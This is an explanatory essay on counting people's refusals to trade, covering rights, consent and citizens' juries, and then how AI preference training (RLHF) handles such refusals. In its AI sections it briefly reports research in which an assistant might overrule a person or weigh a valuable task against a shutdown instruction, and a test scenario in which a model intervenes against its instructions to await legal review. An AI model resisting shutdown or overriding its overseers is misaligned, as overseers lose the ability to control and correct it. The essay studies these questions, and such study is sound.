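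## Taking refusals out of the sum through rights, consent and deliberation

Even with a range, the council has to compare Hannah's loss with her neighbour's longer drive. It could instead give her refusal force by forbidding felling before it adds anything up, letting somebody veto the road, having residents talk the matter through, or reporting a description of the wood alongside the total without pricing it.

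### Rules that come before the sum

Some moral views forbid certain actions even when those actions would produce more welfare overall. The workshop brief *Conceptions of Value in Environmental Decision-Making* (O'Neill and Spash, 2000) gives killing and eliminating species as examples. People often express such constraints as rights. A right removes an option from the list instead of lowering its score, so no one has to assign the right a number.

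British officials can already apply constraints before they analyse costs and benefits in detail. They draw up a long list of options and drop any that fails a "critical success factor". HM Treasury lets them include ethical standards, legal requirements and social acceptability among these factors. If the town adopted "no felling of ancient woodland", officials would drop the road at this stage without calculating its $4,000 lead. The only option they must keep even if it fails is carrying on as before, which serves as a benchmark.

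A refuser can campaign for such a rule and, once it exists, object to any plan that breaks it. She doesn't have to show how much she would lose, and the rule protects one refuser as well as ten. But she depends on whoever writes the rules. A council that required ambulances to reach every home within eight minutes might in effect have chosen the road. If it adopted both rules, it could approve only a road around the wood. If there were no room for one, it would have to decide which rule took priority.

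Many people who believe in rights think that enough harm to others can override a right. Suppose the council will fell the wood only if the other ninety people's total net gain is more than $3,000. Their total is $4,000, so the road goes ahead. With ten refusers, this threshold gives the same result as counting each refusal as −$300, so the council has still put a price on the wood.

The council could avoid this by limiting the kind of reason that counts. It might cut down the wood only to save a life, so no number of quicker journeys would justify doing so. It would still have to decide how likely a death must be before it cuts down the wood, which is the problem Huemer found with thresholds for risk.

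### The cost of protecting life

In *Valuing environmental intangibles, part 3* (Pannell Discussions), the economist David Pannell objects that governments don't protect even human life at all costs. They could prevent some deaths by building a flyover at every busy intersection, but they don't. He thinks it would be wrong to put environmental projects above everything else, because the money could have gone to health care or poor people.

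His example concerns only one part of the right to life. Langlois (1982), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Environmentalism, and Rights*, uses a common distinction between positive rights, which require others to provide something, and negative rights, which require others not to do something. Positive rights are claims on scarce resources, so scarcity limits them. A government that doesn't build a flyover has failed to provide some safety, but it doesn't follow that it may kill a pedestrian to save the same amount of money. Likewise, a rule against felling the wood doesn't oblige the council to spend its whole budget on firebreaks.

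British guidance also treats risk and rescue differently. Officials use a standard price for small changes in the risk of death, because leaving risk out would treat safety as worthless. HM Treasury says this price isn't intended for emergencies or rescues. An official can use it to decide whether a flyover is worth building, but not whether a fire crew should leave someone in a burning car.

This doesn't fully answer Pannell, because governments also build the intersections and so help create the risk. His objection works against an absolute right never to face danger, and against a duty to protect nature whatever it costs. It is much weaker against a rule that the council must not deliberately fell the wood.

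Langlois objects instead that people who make absolute claims often take them to the wrong institution. He argues that if an asthmatic has a right not to suffer for other people's living standards, it must be a right against the polluters, which she should be able to enforce in court. A regulator manages resources that belong to everyone, so it has a duty to weigh everyone's claims.

He supports this with an example from the philosopher John Taurek. A Coast Guard captain can rescue only one of two groups from an erupting volcanic island. Taurek would let the captain toss a coin if he owned the ship. But the captain is a public official and every citizen has an equal claim to the ship, so he should go to the larger group.

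The example shows why numbers matter when people need the same help, but not that the captain may throw passengers overboard to make room for a larger group. The council is in the captain's position when it decides where to station its only ambulance. Whether it is in that position when it fells a wood depends on whether anyone has a right to the wood, which the example doesn't establish.

Courts would also have to make difficult judgements about how much smoke violates the asthmatic's rights, and they could hardly do so without considering what the factory is for. Langlois accepts that enforcing people's rights might allow very little pollution in some cases and quite a lot in others.

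### An owner who won't sell

If Hannah owned the wood, she could turn down every offer without giving a reason, and the council wouldn't need to interpret her refusal. Christmas (2017), in *Incommensurability and Property Rights in the Natural Environment*, argues that incommensurability therefore defeats cost-benefit analysis but not markets. A cost-benefit analyst needs a figure for the wood even if nobody would sell it, whereas an owner in a market who thinks a sale would be wrong can refuse to sell.

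Hannah has this power only if she owns the wood. If the builder owns it, she has to buy it to save it, and she can't offer more than she has. Even people who name a price ask for more when the thing is already theirs. O'Neill and Spash describe a survey from the early 1970s in which bird hunters would pay an average of $247 to preserve a marsh but wanted $1,044 to agree to its destruction.

Some economists would reply that it doesn't matter who owns something at first, as long as people can bargain freely. Langlois recounts the economist Ronald Coase's example of a railway whose sparks burn a farmer's wheat. If bargaining costs nothing, whoever gains more from having the right will end up with it, because they can buy out the other party.

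The reply fails when one party won't sell. Suppose the road is worth $4,000 to everyone else and Hannah has savings of $2,000. If she owns the wood, no offer will persuade her to sell, and if the builder owns it, she can't afford to stop the road. The outcome therefore depends on who gets the right initially. A court that gave it to whoever would gain the most money would have to do the sum that ownership was supposed to avoid.

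Cost-benefit analysis can't settle who should own the wood either, because it takes existing entitlements for granted, as O'Neill and Spash point out. They quote a survey respondent who objected to compensating farmers for protecting wildlife and thought intensive farming was no different from a company dumping chemicals in a river: "If they're doing it, why are we paying them?"

Most governments can force an owner to sell for a public purpose, so ownership doesn't always give a veto. Hannah's refusal might hold only until the council decided the road was important enough.

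### Who can say no to a shared wood

The town's wood belongs to everyone, so the council has to decide whose consent it needs. If all hundred residents must agree, one refuser can block the road. If a majority is enough, the seventy supporters will approve the road. If only the people who live next to the wood have a say, the result may depend on which streets the council includes.

The 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples calls on governments to consult indigenous peoples in good faith before approving projects on their lands, in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent. That means consent given without pressure, before the project starts and with the facts available. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether this gives indigenous peoples a veto.

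In the Niyamgiri hills of Odisha, in eastern India, consulting village assemblies worked much like giving them a veto. The mining company Vedanta wanted bauxite from a hilltop that the Dongria Kondh people hold sacred as the home of their god, Niyam Raja. In April 2013 India's Supreme Court ruled that village assemblies should consider whether the mine would violate their rights, including their right to worship there. All twelve assemblies that met that summer rejected the mine, and the environment ministry refused permission in January 2014.

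Nobody had to work out what the hill was worth to the villagers. But the state government had chosen the twelve villages from more than a hundred in the area, and people elsewhere who might have wanted jobs at the mine had no vote. The final decision also belonged to the ministry, which the court had told to take the assemblies' views into account.

Offers of money can backfire here, as they did in the surveys about peace deals. In a Swiss survey that O'Neill and Spash describe, 50.8% of respondents would have allowed a nuclear waste repository in their community. When the researchers added that the government would compensate all the residents, that share fell to 24.6%. Some people may have seen the payment as a bribe. If the council wants to know whether residents would accept the road, it should probably ask them before it mentions compensation.

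### Talking before deciding

Deliberation lets people who refuse a trade-off be heard without letting them block the decision. Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues (2022), in *Summary for policymakers*, the official summary of an assessment of nature's values by the intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES, recommend it for conflicts like the one at Niyamgiri. A development might bring jobs but destroy a sacred site, and there may be no way to rank these effects or compensate for the loss. They suggest considering both effects "in parallel", for example through respectful discussion with the people affected.

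A citizens' jury is one way to organise this. A small group of residents hears evidence, questions witnesses and makes a recommendation. Judith could explain why she thinks felling the wood is wrong, and the jurors would have to consider her reasons, which is how Sagoff thought a citizen's claim should be treated. They could also change the question, which survey respondents usually can't. O'Neill and Spash warn that the results are often unclear and sometimes inconsistent, so officials may not know how to use them.

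A jury can also leave refusers out by accident. If the council draws twelve jurors at random from the hundred residents, it has about a one-in-four chance of picking none of the ten refusers. Any refusers it does pick may say little. O'Neill and Spash note that "willingness to say" can be as unequal as willingness to pay. If the jurors can't agree, they will probably vote, and the refusers may lose.

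The Environment Agency tried a related method in the New Forest, in southern England, while preparing a local environmental plan. It held workshops where selected interest groups agreed on criteria for judging what mattered most, including scientific knowledge, the local economy and what made the area distinctive. The groups set different priorities from the agency's draft, and the agency agreed to follow theirs before putting the revised plan out for public consultation. Participants weren't asked for a price, so the workshops can't show whether discussion makes people more willing to give one.

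In another method, deliberative monetary valuation, researchers do ask people for a price, but only after they have discussed the matter. In a study published in 2011, Jasper Kenter and colleagues had villagers in the Solomon Islands choose between packages that combined different levels of forest protection with different costs. At first the villagers were willing to pay an average of about 30% of their household income. After group discussions and exercises, they wouldn't trade away the most important benefits of the forest at any cost in the survey.

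Refusals therefore rose after deliberation. This fits the authors' view that the villagers had learned more about what the forest meant to them, though an analyst who wanted a figure would call it a failure. The villagers had discussed what they stood to lose, unlike the people whom researchers had challenged to give up protected values.

Orr objects that deliberation requires too much of citizens. A resident with two jobs and small children can answer a survey in ten minutes, but may be unable to spend four evenings in the town hall. Only a few people have to serve on a jury, and the council could pay them, but everyone else then has to trust twelve neighbours they didn't elect. This seems reasonable for a single decision about an ancient wood, but would be much harder to justify for every road repair.

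This kind of participation is still rare. Inter Press Service reported that, of more than 1,000 valuation studies reviewed for the IPBES assessment, only 2% consulted affected people about their findings and 1% involved them at every step.

### Helping people construct a value

The psychologists Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argued that people can care strongly about nature without having a dollar value in mind. A survey therefore has to help people build a value rather than simply uncover one, and they proposed using small groups to do this.

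As evidence, they cite an experiment in which people compared deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society, which was $1 million for some people and $10,000 for others. On average, both groups judged a death from alcohol to be about nine-tenths as serious as the standard, which implies a cost of about $910,000 in the first group and $8,900 in the second. People had consistent views about which deaths were worse, but no consistent dollar values for them.

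The proposed method has four steps:

1. Between three and ten small groups, chosen for their different interests, list everything about the damage that matters to them.
2. Each group scores the possible outcomes for every item from 0 to 100 and says how much each item matters compared with the others. If a group says that A matters twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C, the analyst checks that it thinks A matters eight times as much as C.
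3. The analyst combines the scores and converts the total into dollars, using something with a known price, such as a ton of fish lost to a fishery.
4. The analyst changes the scores and weights to see which disagreements affect the result most, then asks the groups whether they could accept small adjustments.

Gregory and colleagues expected fewer refusals because the method doesn't ask anyone to pay. In an earlier survey about air quality, 35% of respondents refused to name a sum or offered nothing, though their other answers showed they valued the improvement. The method should help people who object to paying for damage that somebody else caused.

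This method would help Hannah much less. Suppose she says that losing the wood would be five times as bad as losing the cricket pitch, and the town values the pitch at $2,000. The method then values the wood at $10,000, although she would turn down $1 billion. If she gives the wood lexical priority, no multiple is large enough and she can't honestly complete the second step. Gregory and colleagues accept that some people will find it repugnant to put numbers on such things. They also warn that groups who refuse to take part may have their views left out.

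In *More or Less Pluralistic?*, Lo criticises methods that deal with conflicting values by making people think in a particular way, because this decides in advance which values count. If an analyst counts the exercise as a success only when people learn to make trade-offs, a refuser can't be right. A jury can have the opposite bias. If the chair allows only arguments about the common good, Judith can speak freely but Hannah can't mention her morning walks.

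### Reporting what has no price

The council could also leave the wood out of the total and describe its loss alongside, as HM Treasury advises for effects that officials can't price. The Treasury's summary table for decision makers has a separate column for such effects, and it defines value for money as a balanced judgement that includes them. Officials may not reject a proposal just because the ratio of its benefits to its costs is below some threshold. Even a ratio below one can be acceptable if the unpriced benefits are large enough. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that decision makers still relied too heavily on these ratios.

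The next step can still involve a number. The Treasury suggests working out how much an unpriced benefit would have to be worth to change the result, then explaining whether it is likely to be worth that much. For the road, the council would again ask whether the ten refusers would lose more than $400 each on average. Writing down the answer lets readers see the council's judgement.

Hannah can't insist on having her loss left out of the total, though. The Treasury tells officials to express effects in money wherever they can, whether or not anyone would accept money for them. If an official could estimate the value of living near the wood from house prices, that figure could go into the total whatever Hannah said.

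US agencies have returned to the 2003 version of their guidance, Circular A-4, after the 2023 version was withdrawn. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had prepared the 2023 version with public comment and peer review, according to OMB's *Circular No. A-4*. Febrizio and colleagues found that the final 2023 version dropped the draft's warning that relying on a seriously incomplete monetary analysis could be misleading. It kept a warning that such an analysis might summarise a policy's net benefits inadequately.

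A January 2025 executive order led to the withdrawal. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, there had been no call for peer review or public comment on the change nearly ten months later. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, still argues for an update, with some caveats.

Under the restored circular, agencies should also discuss important effects they can't quantify. If these could affect the result, an agency should calculate how large an unquantified cost would have to be to cancel a rule's net benefits. This is essentially the British method, so in both countries officials can describe a refuser's loss in words and then ask whether it is worth more than a certain sum.

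A description also isn't guaranteed to affect the decision. A minister can read that residents regard a wood as irreplaceable and approve the road anyway. Pascual and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of published valuation studies report being used in a policy decision, so people who do name a price may have little influence either.

### Whether the trade-off goes away

Pannell argues that every decision about the environment implicitly puts a dollar value on it. If the council gives up a net gain of $4,000 to keep the wood, it seems to have valued the wood at $4,000 or more. But if the council was following a rule, it might have given up $4 million just as readily. The $4,000 is what the rule cost on this occasion, and it doesn't measure how much the council valued the wood.

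The loss is still real, and some of it may fall on a patient who waits longer for an ambulance. With rights and vetoes, the conflict remains but is settled earlier, when somebody writes the rule, decides who owns the land or chooses which villages vote. In deliberation, the people who pick the participants and the options have some of the same power. If unpriced effects go in a separate column, whoever reads the table makes the trade-off at the end.

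Settling the matter early has some advantages. If the town makes a rule about all its ancient woods before anyone proposes a road, residents can consider it without knowing who will gain or lose from the next plan. And because a developer can keep making offers and needs the town to say yes only once, the rule also protects refusers from having to win the same argument every year.

The disadvantage is that the people who will be worse off under the rule may not know it yet. A resident who later develops a heart condition had no special reason to speak up about ambulances when the town made the rule. The council could publish the rule's drawbacks each time it blocks a plan, including any delay to ambulances, and let residents vote on whether to keep the rule.

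## AI systems trained on many people's preferences

Developers of AI systems often collect people's preferences and train the systems to satisfy them, so they have to decide how to count people who refuse to trade one good for another. The disagreements they face are similar to those in a town where a hundred residents vote on a rule about its woods, but an AI system can have millions of users.

### Three decisions for designers

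Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, examines the idea that an AI system should act on society's combined ethical views instead of its designers' own. He argues that society has no single combined view, because the result depends on three decisions the designers must make.

An AI system can't start learning what people want until its designers have settled three questions, so they can't "let the AI figure it out". The first is standing, or whose views count. A self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive ignores the views of everyone else who has to live with its pollution. The second is measurement, or how to find out what people think. An environmentalist who happens to drive fast will seem to want speed if the system learns from her driving, and fuel economy if it learns from her answers to questions. The third is aggregation, or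 how to combine the views collected.

Baum gives a hard case for aggregation in which two protected values conflict. One person thinks nobody may ever put excessive pollution into the environment, and another thinks nobody may ever stop people from driving however they like. A system that tried to measure these views could score both as infinitely strong, in opposite directions. The council faced the same problem when one resident refused to give up the wood and another refused to give up emergency access.

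The designers could assign every view a finite strength, but Baum points out that this distorts the views of people with protected values. How much the distortion matters depends on what the system is for. If it only estimates how much a policy would harm each person, a finite figure may be accurate, since refusing every trade doesn't make a loss infinite. But if the designers say the system acts on people's ethical views, both drivers and environmentalists could fairly complain that it has misrepresented their views.

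Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, agree that designers can't avoid moral decisions by combining other people's opinions. They argue that combining opinions only moves those decisions elsewhere, often where few people will notice them. One such place is the formula that turns people's choices into scores.

### How preference training scores an answer

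The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual steps:

1. An AI model writes two answers to the same question, and a person called a rater picks the better one.
2. Engineers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score.
3. They train the first model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

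The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives it in two equivalent forms. If answer A has the score a and answer B has the score b, the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Only the gap between the scores matters. The table shows the gap that fits each pattern of choices.

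| Share of choices that favour A | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 |
| 100% | No finite gap |

Suppose each of the town's hundred residents reads two draft recommendations, one to build the road and one to keep the wood, and picks one. Seventy pick the road, so it scores 0.85 higher. All thirty objectors have the same influence, because someone who would accept $150 for the wood and someone who would refuse $1 billion have each made one choice. The method prevents a single refuser from blocking the road only by ignoring how strongly people feel.

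Engineers have trouble representing "never" when they score one person's preferences. Hannah picks the wood every time, so if they fit scores to her choices alone, a larger gap between the wood's score and the alternative's always fits better. In practice, the gap stops growing when the engineers end the training or penalise large scores, so its size depends on their settings.

Even an infinite gap wouldn't show that the wood matters infinitely to Hannah, because the formula bases the gap on how consistently she chooses, not on how strongly she cares. She would also pick $101 over $100 every time, so the formula would require an infinite gap there too.

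"I can't compare these" causes a different problem, because a single set of scores may not fit all of a person's choices. If a rater who can't compare two answers has to choose and picks at random, the answers end up with equal scores. But in the small-improvement test, a resident who can't choose between the wood and a payment still can't choose when the payment rises by $500. The wood would need the same score as both payments, which is impossible because she always prefers the larger one.

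*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the assumption she violates, that every answer to every question can be scored with an ordinary number and that the gaps between scores determine how often people choose each answer. People also violate it by choosing in circles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) and by differing from one another. If a hundred people choose the road 70% of the time overall, seventy of them could always choose it, or each of the hundred could choose it 70% of the time. To work out how preferences vary between raters, engineers need people to rank at least three answers at a time.

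Researchers seldom discuss whether choices of this kind are a good measure of what people value. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most used preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never defined.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Forcing people to choose can also make them look irrational. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove this in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* for a person who can't compare two options. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and an AI system that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat the change as a mistake.

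This matters because of another of their results, about when an AI assistant has reason to leave decisions to a person. In their model, only the person knows what she wants. The assistant learns about it from her choices, and can then act, let her decide or do nothing. If she always chooses rationally, the assistant always has reason to let her decide. If she makes mistakes, it stays under her control only if it also keeps track of its uncertainty about what she wants. An assistant that mistook a gap in her ranking for an error might therefore overrule her when it should have asked.

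Benavoli and colleagues conclude that AI systems need to allow for incomplete preferences. They also want to allow "non-Archimedean" utilities, in which some values are infinitely larger than others. Their example is an instruction to shut down. If an assistant weighs this instruction against the value of finishing its task, a valuable enough task could outweigh it. They therefore give the instruction lexical priority, using utilities with several levels, similar to the council's lists of numbers.

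A designer may actually want an assistant never to disobey a shutdown instruction, but that rule could run into the problem with risk that Huemer described. If any chance of disobeying outweighs the whole task, the assistant might have to stop work whenever a garbled message could conceivably be a shutdown instruction.

Contradictory ratings are common. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where the same person rated nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 29.2% of pairs with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

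The researchers then examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of them. For example, one person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. They thought the rater had formed a preference on the spot in another 14. One of these raters gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. They attributed four cases to errors such as careless reading, and only one to a genuine but unsettled view.

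These inconsistencies affect the totals. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether leaving them out would improve AI models trained on the data.

Dropping raters who seem unreliable could also exclude the wrong people. The researchers have no category for raters who find two considerations incomparable. Someone who can't rank balance against frankness might well score the Kanye West answer differently on different days. If a developer dropped her as unreliable, her view would be lost, as protesters' views are when survey analysts drop them. Hannah would look like an ideal rater because she picks the wood every time. A button marked "I can't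 compare these" would help developers distinguish raters who can't compare the options from those who answer carelessly, especially if the rater then saw a slightly improved version of one option.

### Giving different people different answers

Some researchers want AI systems to reflect the differing values of many people instead of one averaged set, an aim known as pluralistic alignment. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) distinguished three forms of it, which Kazeev and Phan summarise in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026).

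In Overton pluralism, the system presents the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people consider acceptable in public debate. If someone asked whether the town should build the road, the system would explain the case for faster ambulances, what Hannah would lose and why Judith thinks the felling would be wrong. Nobody would have to name a price, and the answer would include Judith's refusal and her reasons.

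But somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and they might exclude "no amount would be enough" as too extreme. *Justice After Identity* (2026) also warns that AI models may produce "polished reconciliations where genuine disagreement remains", or abstract statements that don't specify whose interests must give way. For example, it would be true that everyone in the town cares about both nature and safety, but saying only that would leave out the ten residents who refuse to trade the wood for any amount of money.

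In steerable pluralism, the system adopts the values of whoever is using it. Hannah's assistant would turn down every offer for the wood, and a supporter's assistant would help him write to the council in favour of the road. The system represents each refusal exactly as the person means it, because it never combines the refusal with other people's preferences. If the residents' assistants tried to negotiate a deal, Hannah's would reject every proposal and the town would be no closer to a decision.

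In distributional pluralism, the system's answers match the spread of opinion in the population. If people asked it a hundred times about the road, it would favour the road in about seventy answers and oppose it in thirty, and in ten of those thirty it would say that no sum could make up for the wood. This would help a researcher simulate a survey. But a person who asked only once would get one view and might not realise there were others.

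### When everyone gets the same result

These approaches can work in conversation because different people can get different answers, but the whole town has to live with the same decision about the wood. If the council lets an AI system decide whether to issue the felling permit, a summary of every reasonable view won't settle the matter. If the system can be steered towards particular values, the council has to choose whose values to use.

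If the system matches the distribution of opinion, it decides by a lottery in which the wood has a 30% chance of being kept. That might seem fair to the minority, but only felling is permanent. If the system drew again every year, the wood would have less than a 3% chance of surviving three draws.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested how AI models handle decisions that they can't avoid by presenting both sides. In one scenario, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. It has instructions to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that it must act immediately to prevent a harmful spill. It can enter a code to intervene, or wait. The researchers considered both choices defensible and mainly measured whether each model chose consistently.

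They gave nine leading models three dilemmas of this kind, and none was consistent across all three. In the most extreme case, rewording a scenario without changing any morally relevant fact changed how often a model acted by 99 percentage points. So even if the council settled on a way to weigh the wood against the road, it couldn't assume the system would apply it reliably. Consistency alone wouldn't be enough, since a system could consistently favour the road in every disputed case.

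### Agreed norms, fixed floors and missing weights

Some critics think developers should stop trying to satisfy combined preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a single score can't represent even one person's values if she has gaps in her ranking. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedoms.

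They suggest modelling such decisions in three steps. People first evaluate the options by each of their values separately, then try to combine the results into one ranking, and then decide. The second step can fail, and a system should be able to represent that failure, for instance with several scores or a range, as the council did with its sets of utility functions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that when an AI system affects many people, everyone with a stake in it should negotiate and agree on norms suited to its role. The residents might agree that a system advising the council must report refusals separately and never convert them into dollars, and that an assistant helping Hannah with a letter may argue only for her side. People who disagree about the wood could accept both norms, just as people on opposite sides of a lawsuit can agree on how judges and lawyers should behave.

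Agreement may be harder to reach when a norm affects the outcome. Judith might insist that no public system ever recommend felling an ancient wood. If everyone has to agree, she can block the norms as easily as a refuser with a veto could block the road. Kazeev and Phan worry about the opposite problem, that people with harmful values might agree on harmful norms. Even norms that everyone accepts may not settle whether a system should issue the permit.

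Kazeev and Phan want developers to make AI systems as competent as possible within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law, which preferences can't override. They cite surveys in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt in which about nine in ten people said it was common to get a job through personal connections. An AI system that adapted to local practice might help people get jobs this way, and so help keep the practice going.

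Above the floor, they think AI systems should adapt to people's differing values, and they count growth versus conservation as a legitimate disagreement. The floor would therefore stop a system from exaggerating how much time the road would save ambulances, but it wouldn't settle whether to build it.

Critics object that the floor reflects the values of one culture. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it depends on something other than popular opinion: accuracy depends on the facts, competence on results, honesty on what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness on whether officials apply rules predictably. This is a good answer to the charge that accuracy is a local taste, but a less convincing reason for the floor to override everything else. Researchers can measure how predictably officials apply the law, but they can't measure how much predictability should count when a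 law is unjust.

The floor is also a refusal to trade. Kazeev and Phan say a system must not deceive people for their own good, however much good it would do. Judith says the town must not fell an ancient wood, however much time it would save. The first refusal becomes a limit on what the system may do, while the second is only one of many views the system should take into account. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as the harm a dishonest system could do to millions of users, but they have to come from an argument about honesty and woods, not from the fact that someone refuses to trade.

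In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) doubts that developers could ever find the right weights for competing values. The argument comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. On this view, more research won't help because no correct weights exist.

Developers could keep a separate score for each value and reject an option only if another scores at least as well on every value and better on at least one. Spizzirri replies that this just postpones the problem. To act, the system still has to pick one of the remaining options, and it can do so only by weighting the values, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person, and asking a person isn't practical for every decision. Written principles don't avoid the difficulty either, since an instruction to be "helpful and harmless" doesn't include a rule for when the two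 conflict.

This argument doesn't show that the goods can't be ranked. As Chang pointed out, people can often rank goods that they can't measure in the same units. Some weights can also be clearly wrong even if no single set is right, as in Sen's example of Nero. A road round the wood might be better than both of the town's other options over a wide range of weights. If so, the system would need to ask a person only about cases where the best option depends on which reasonable weights it uses. That could still be too many cases for a system that answers millions of questions a day, but a town rarely has to decide whether to fell an ancient wood, so a person could review those decisions.

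The developers would then have to decide whom the system should ask. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that this makes alignment a matter of governance. Developers, users and the people a system affects often want different things, so the useful question is whether the system is aligned enough, for whom and with what sacrifices. LaCroix thinks institutions should keep reviewing the answer and let the people affected contest it. In the town, that would mean giving Hannah someone to appeal to as well as a way to enter her preferences.

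### Whether AI models recognise a missing ranking

A system can refer hard cases to a person only if it recognises them. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang tested this ability in four AI models in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (August 2026). They gave the models information about people's preferences and asked questions about it, including some that the information wasn't enough to answer.

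For example, suppose a resident ranks the wood first, ambulance access second, the cricket pitch third and the bus service fourth. Her ranking doesn't show whether she would rather have the wood and the bus service or ambulance access and the cricket pitch. On such questions, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained twenty. Their answers rarely included any mention that this was an assumption.

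In effect, the models gave the top item lexical priority. A model advising the council could therefore make the reverse of the usual mistake with refusals, reporting that a resident who merely likes the wood best would give up everything else in the town to keep it.

On another task, the models received a list of comparisons, such as "A over B" and "B over C", and had to determine whether one item ranked above another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave a definite answer when no chain of comparisons connected the two items. GPT-5.2 and an open model from OpenAI tended to end the search too soon and answer that the ranking couldn't be determined when it could. Adding "not enough information" as an option helped Gemini, but Claude then chose it even for questions that had an answer.

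Letting the models write and run programs didn't help with the bundles. They built their assumption into the code, and every answer was wrong. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

Such mistakes could also affect training, because AI models increasingly replace human raters, as Ghafouri and colleagues note. A model that rates answers may have no settled preference between them. In an experiment reported in *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer questions about their preferences with "equal" or "depends". They gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. If the researchers had allowed only two options, they would have recorded a preference every time.

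In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran an experiment that resembles the small-improvement test and allowed only two options. They took 100 statements describing outcomes and had an AI model write three better and three worse versions of each. Other models then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed a comparison if improving an outcome never made the model choose it less often.

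GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the comparisons, or 58.6% when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, with 54.1% and 74.3%. The test is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues interpret the failures as incoherent values, but some may reflect gaps in the model's preferences. A model that had no ranking of two outcomes, and was forced to pick one arbitrarily, could fail in the same way as a model whose preferences contradicted each other.
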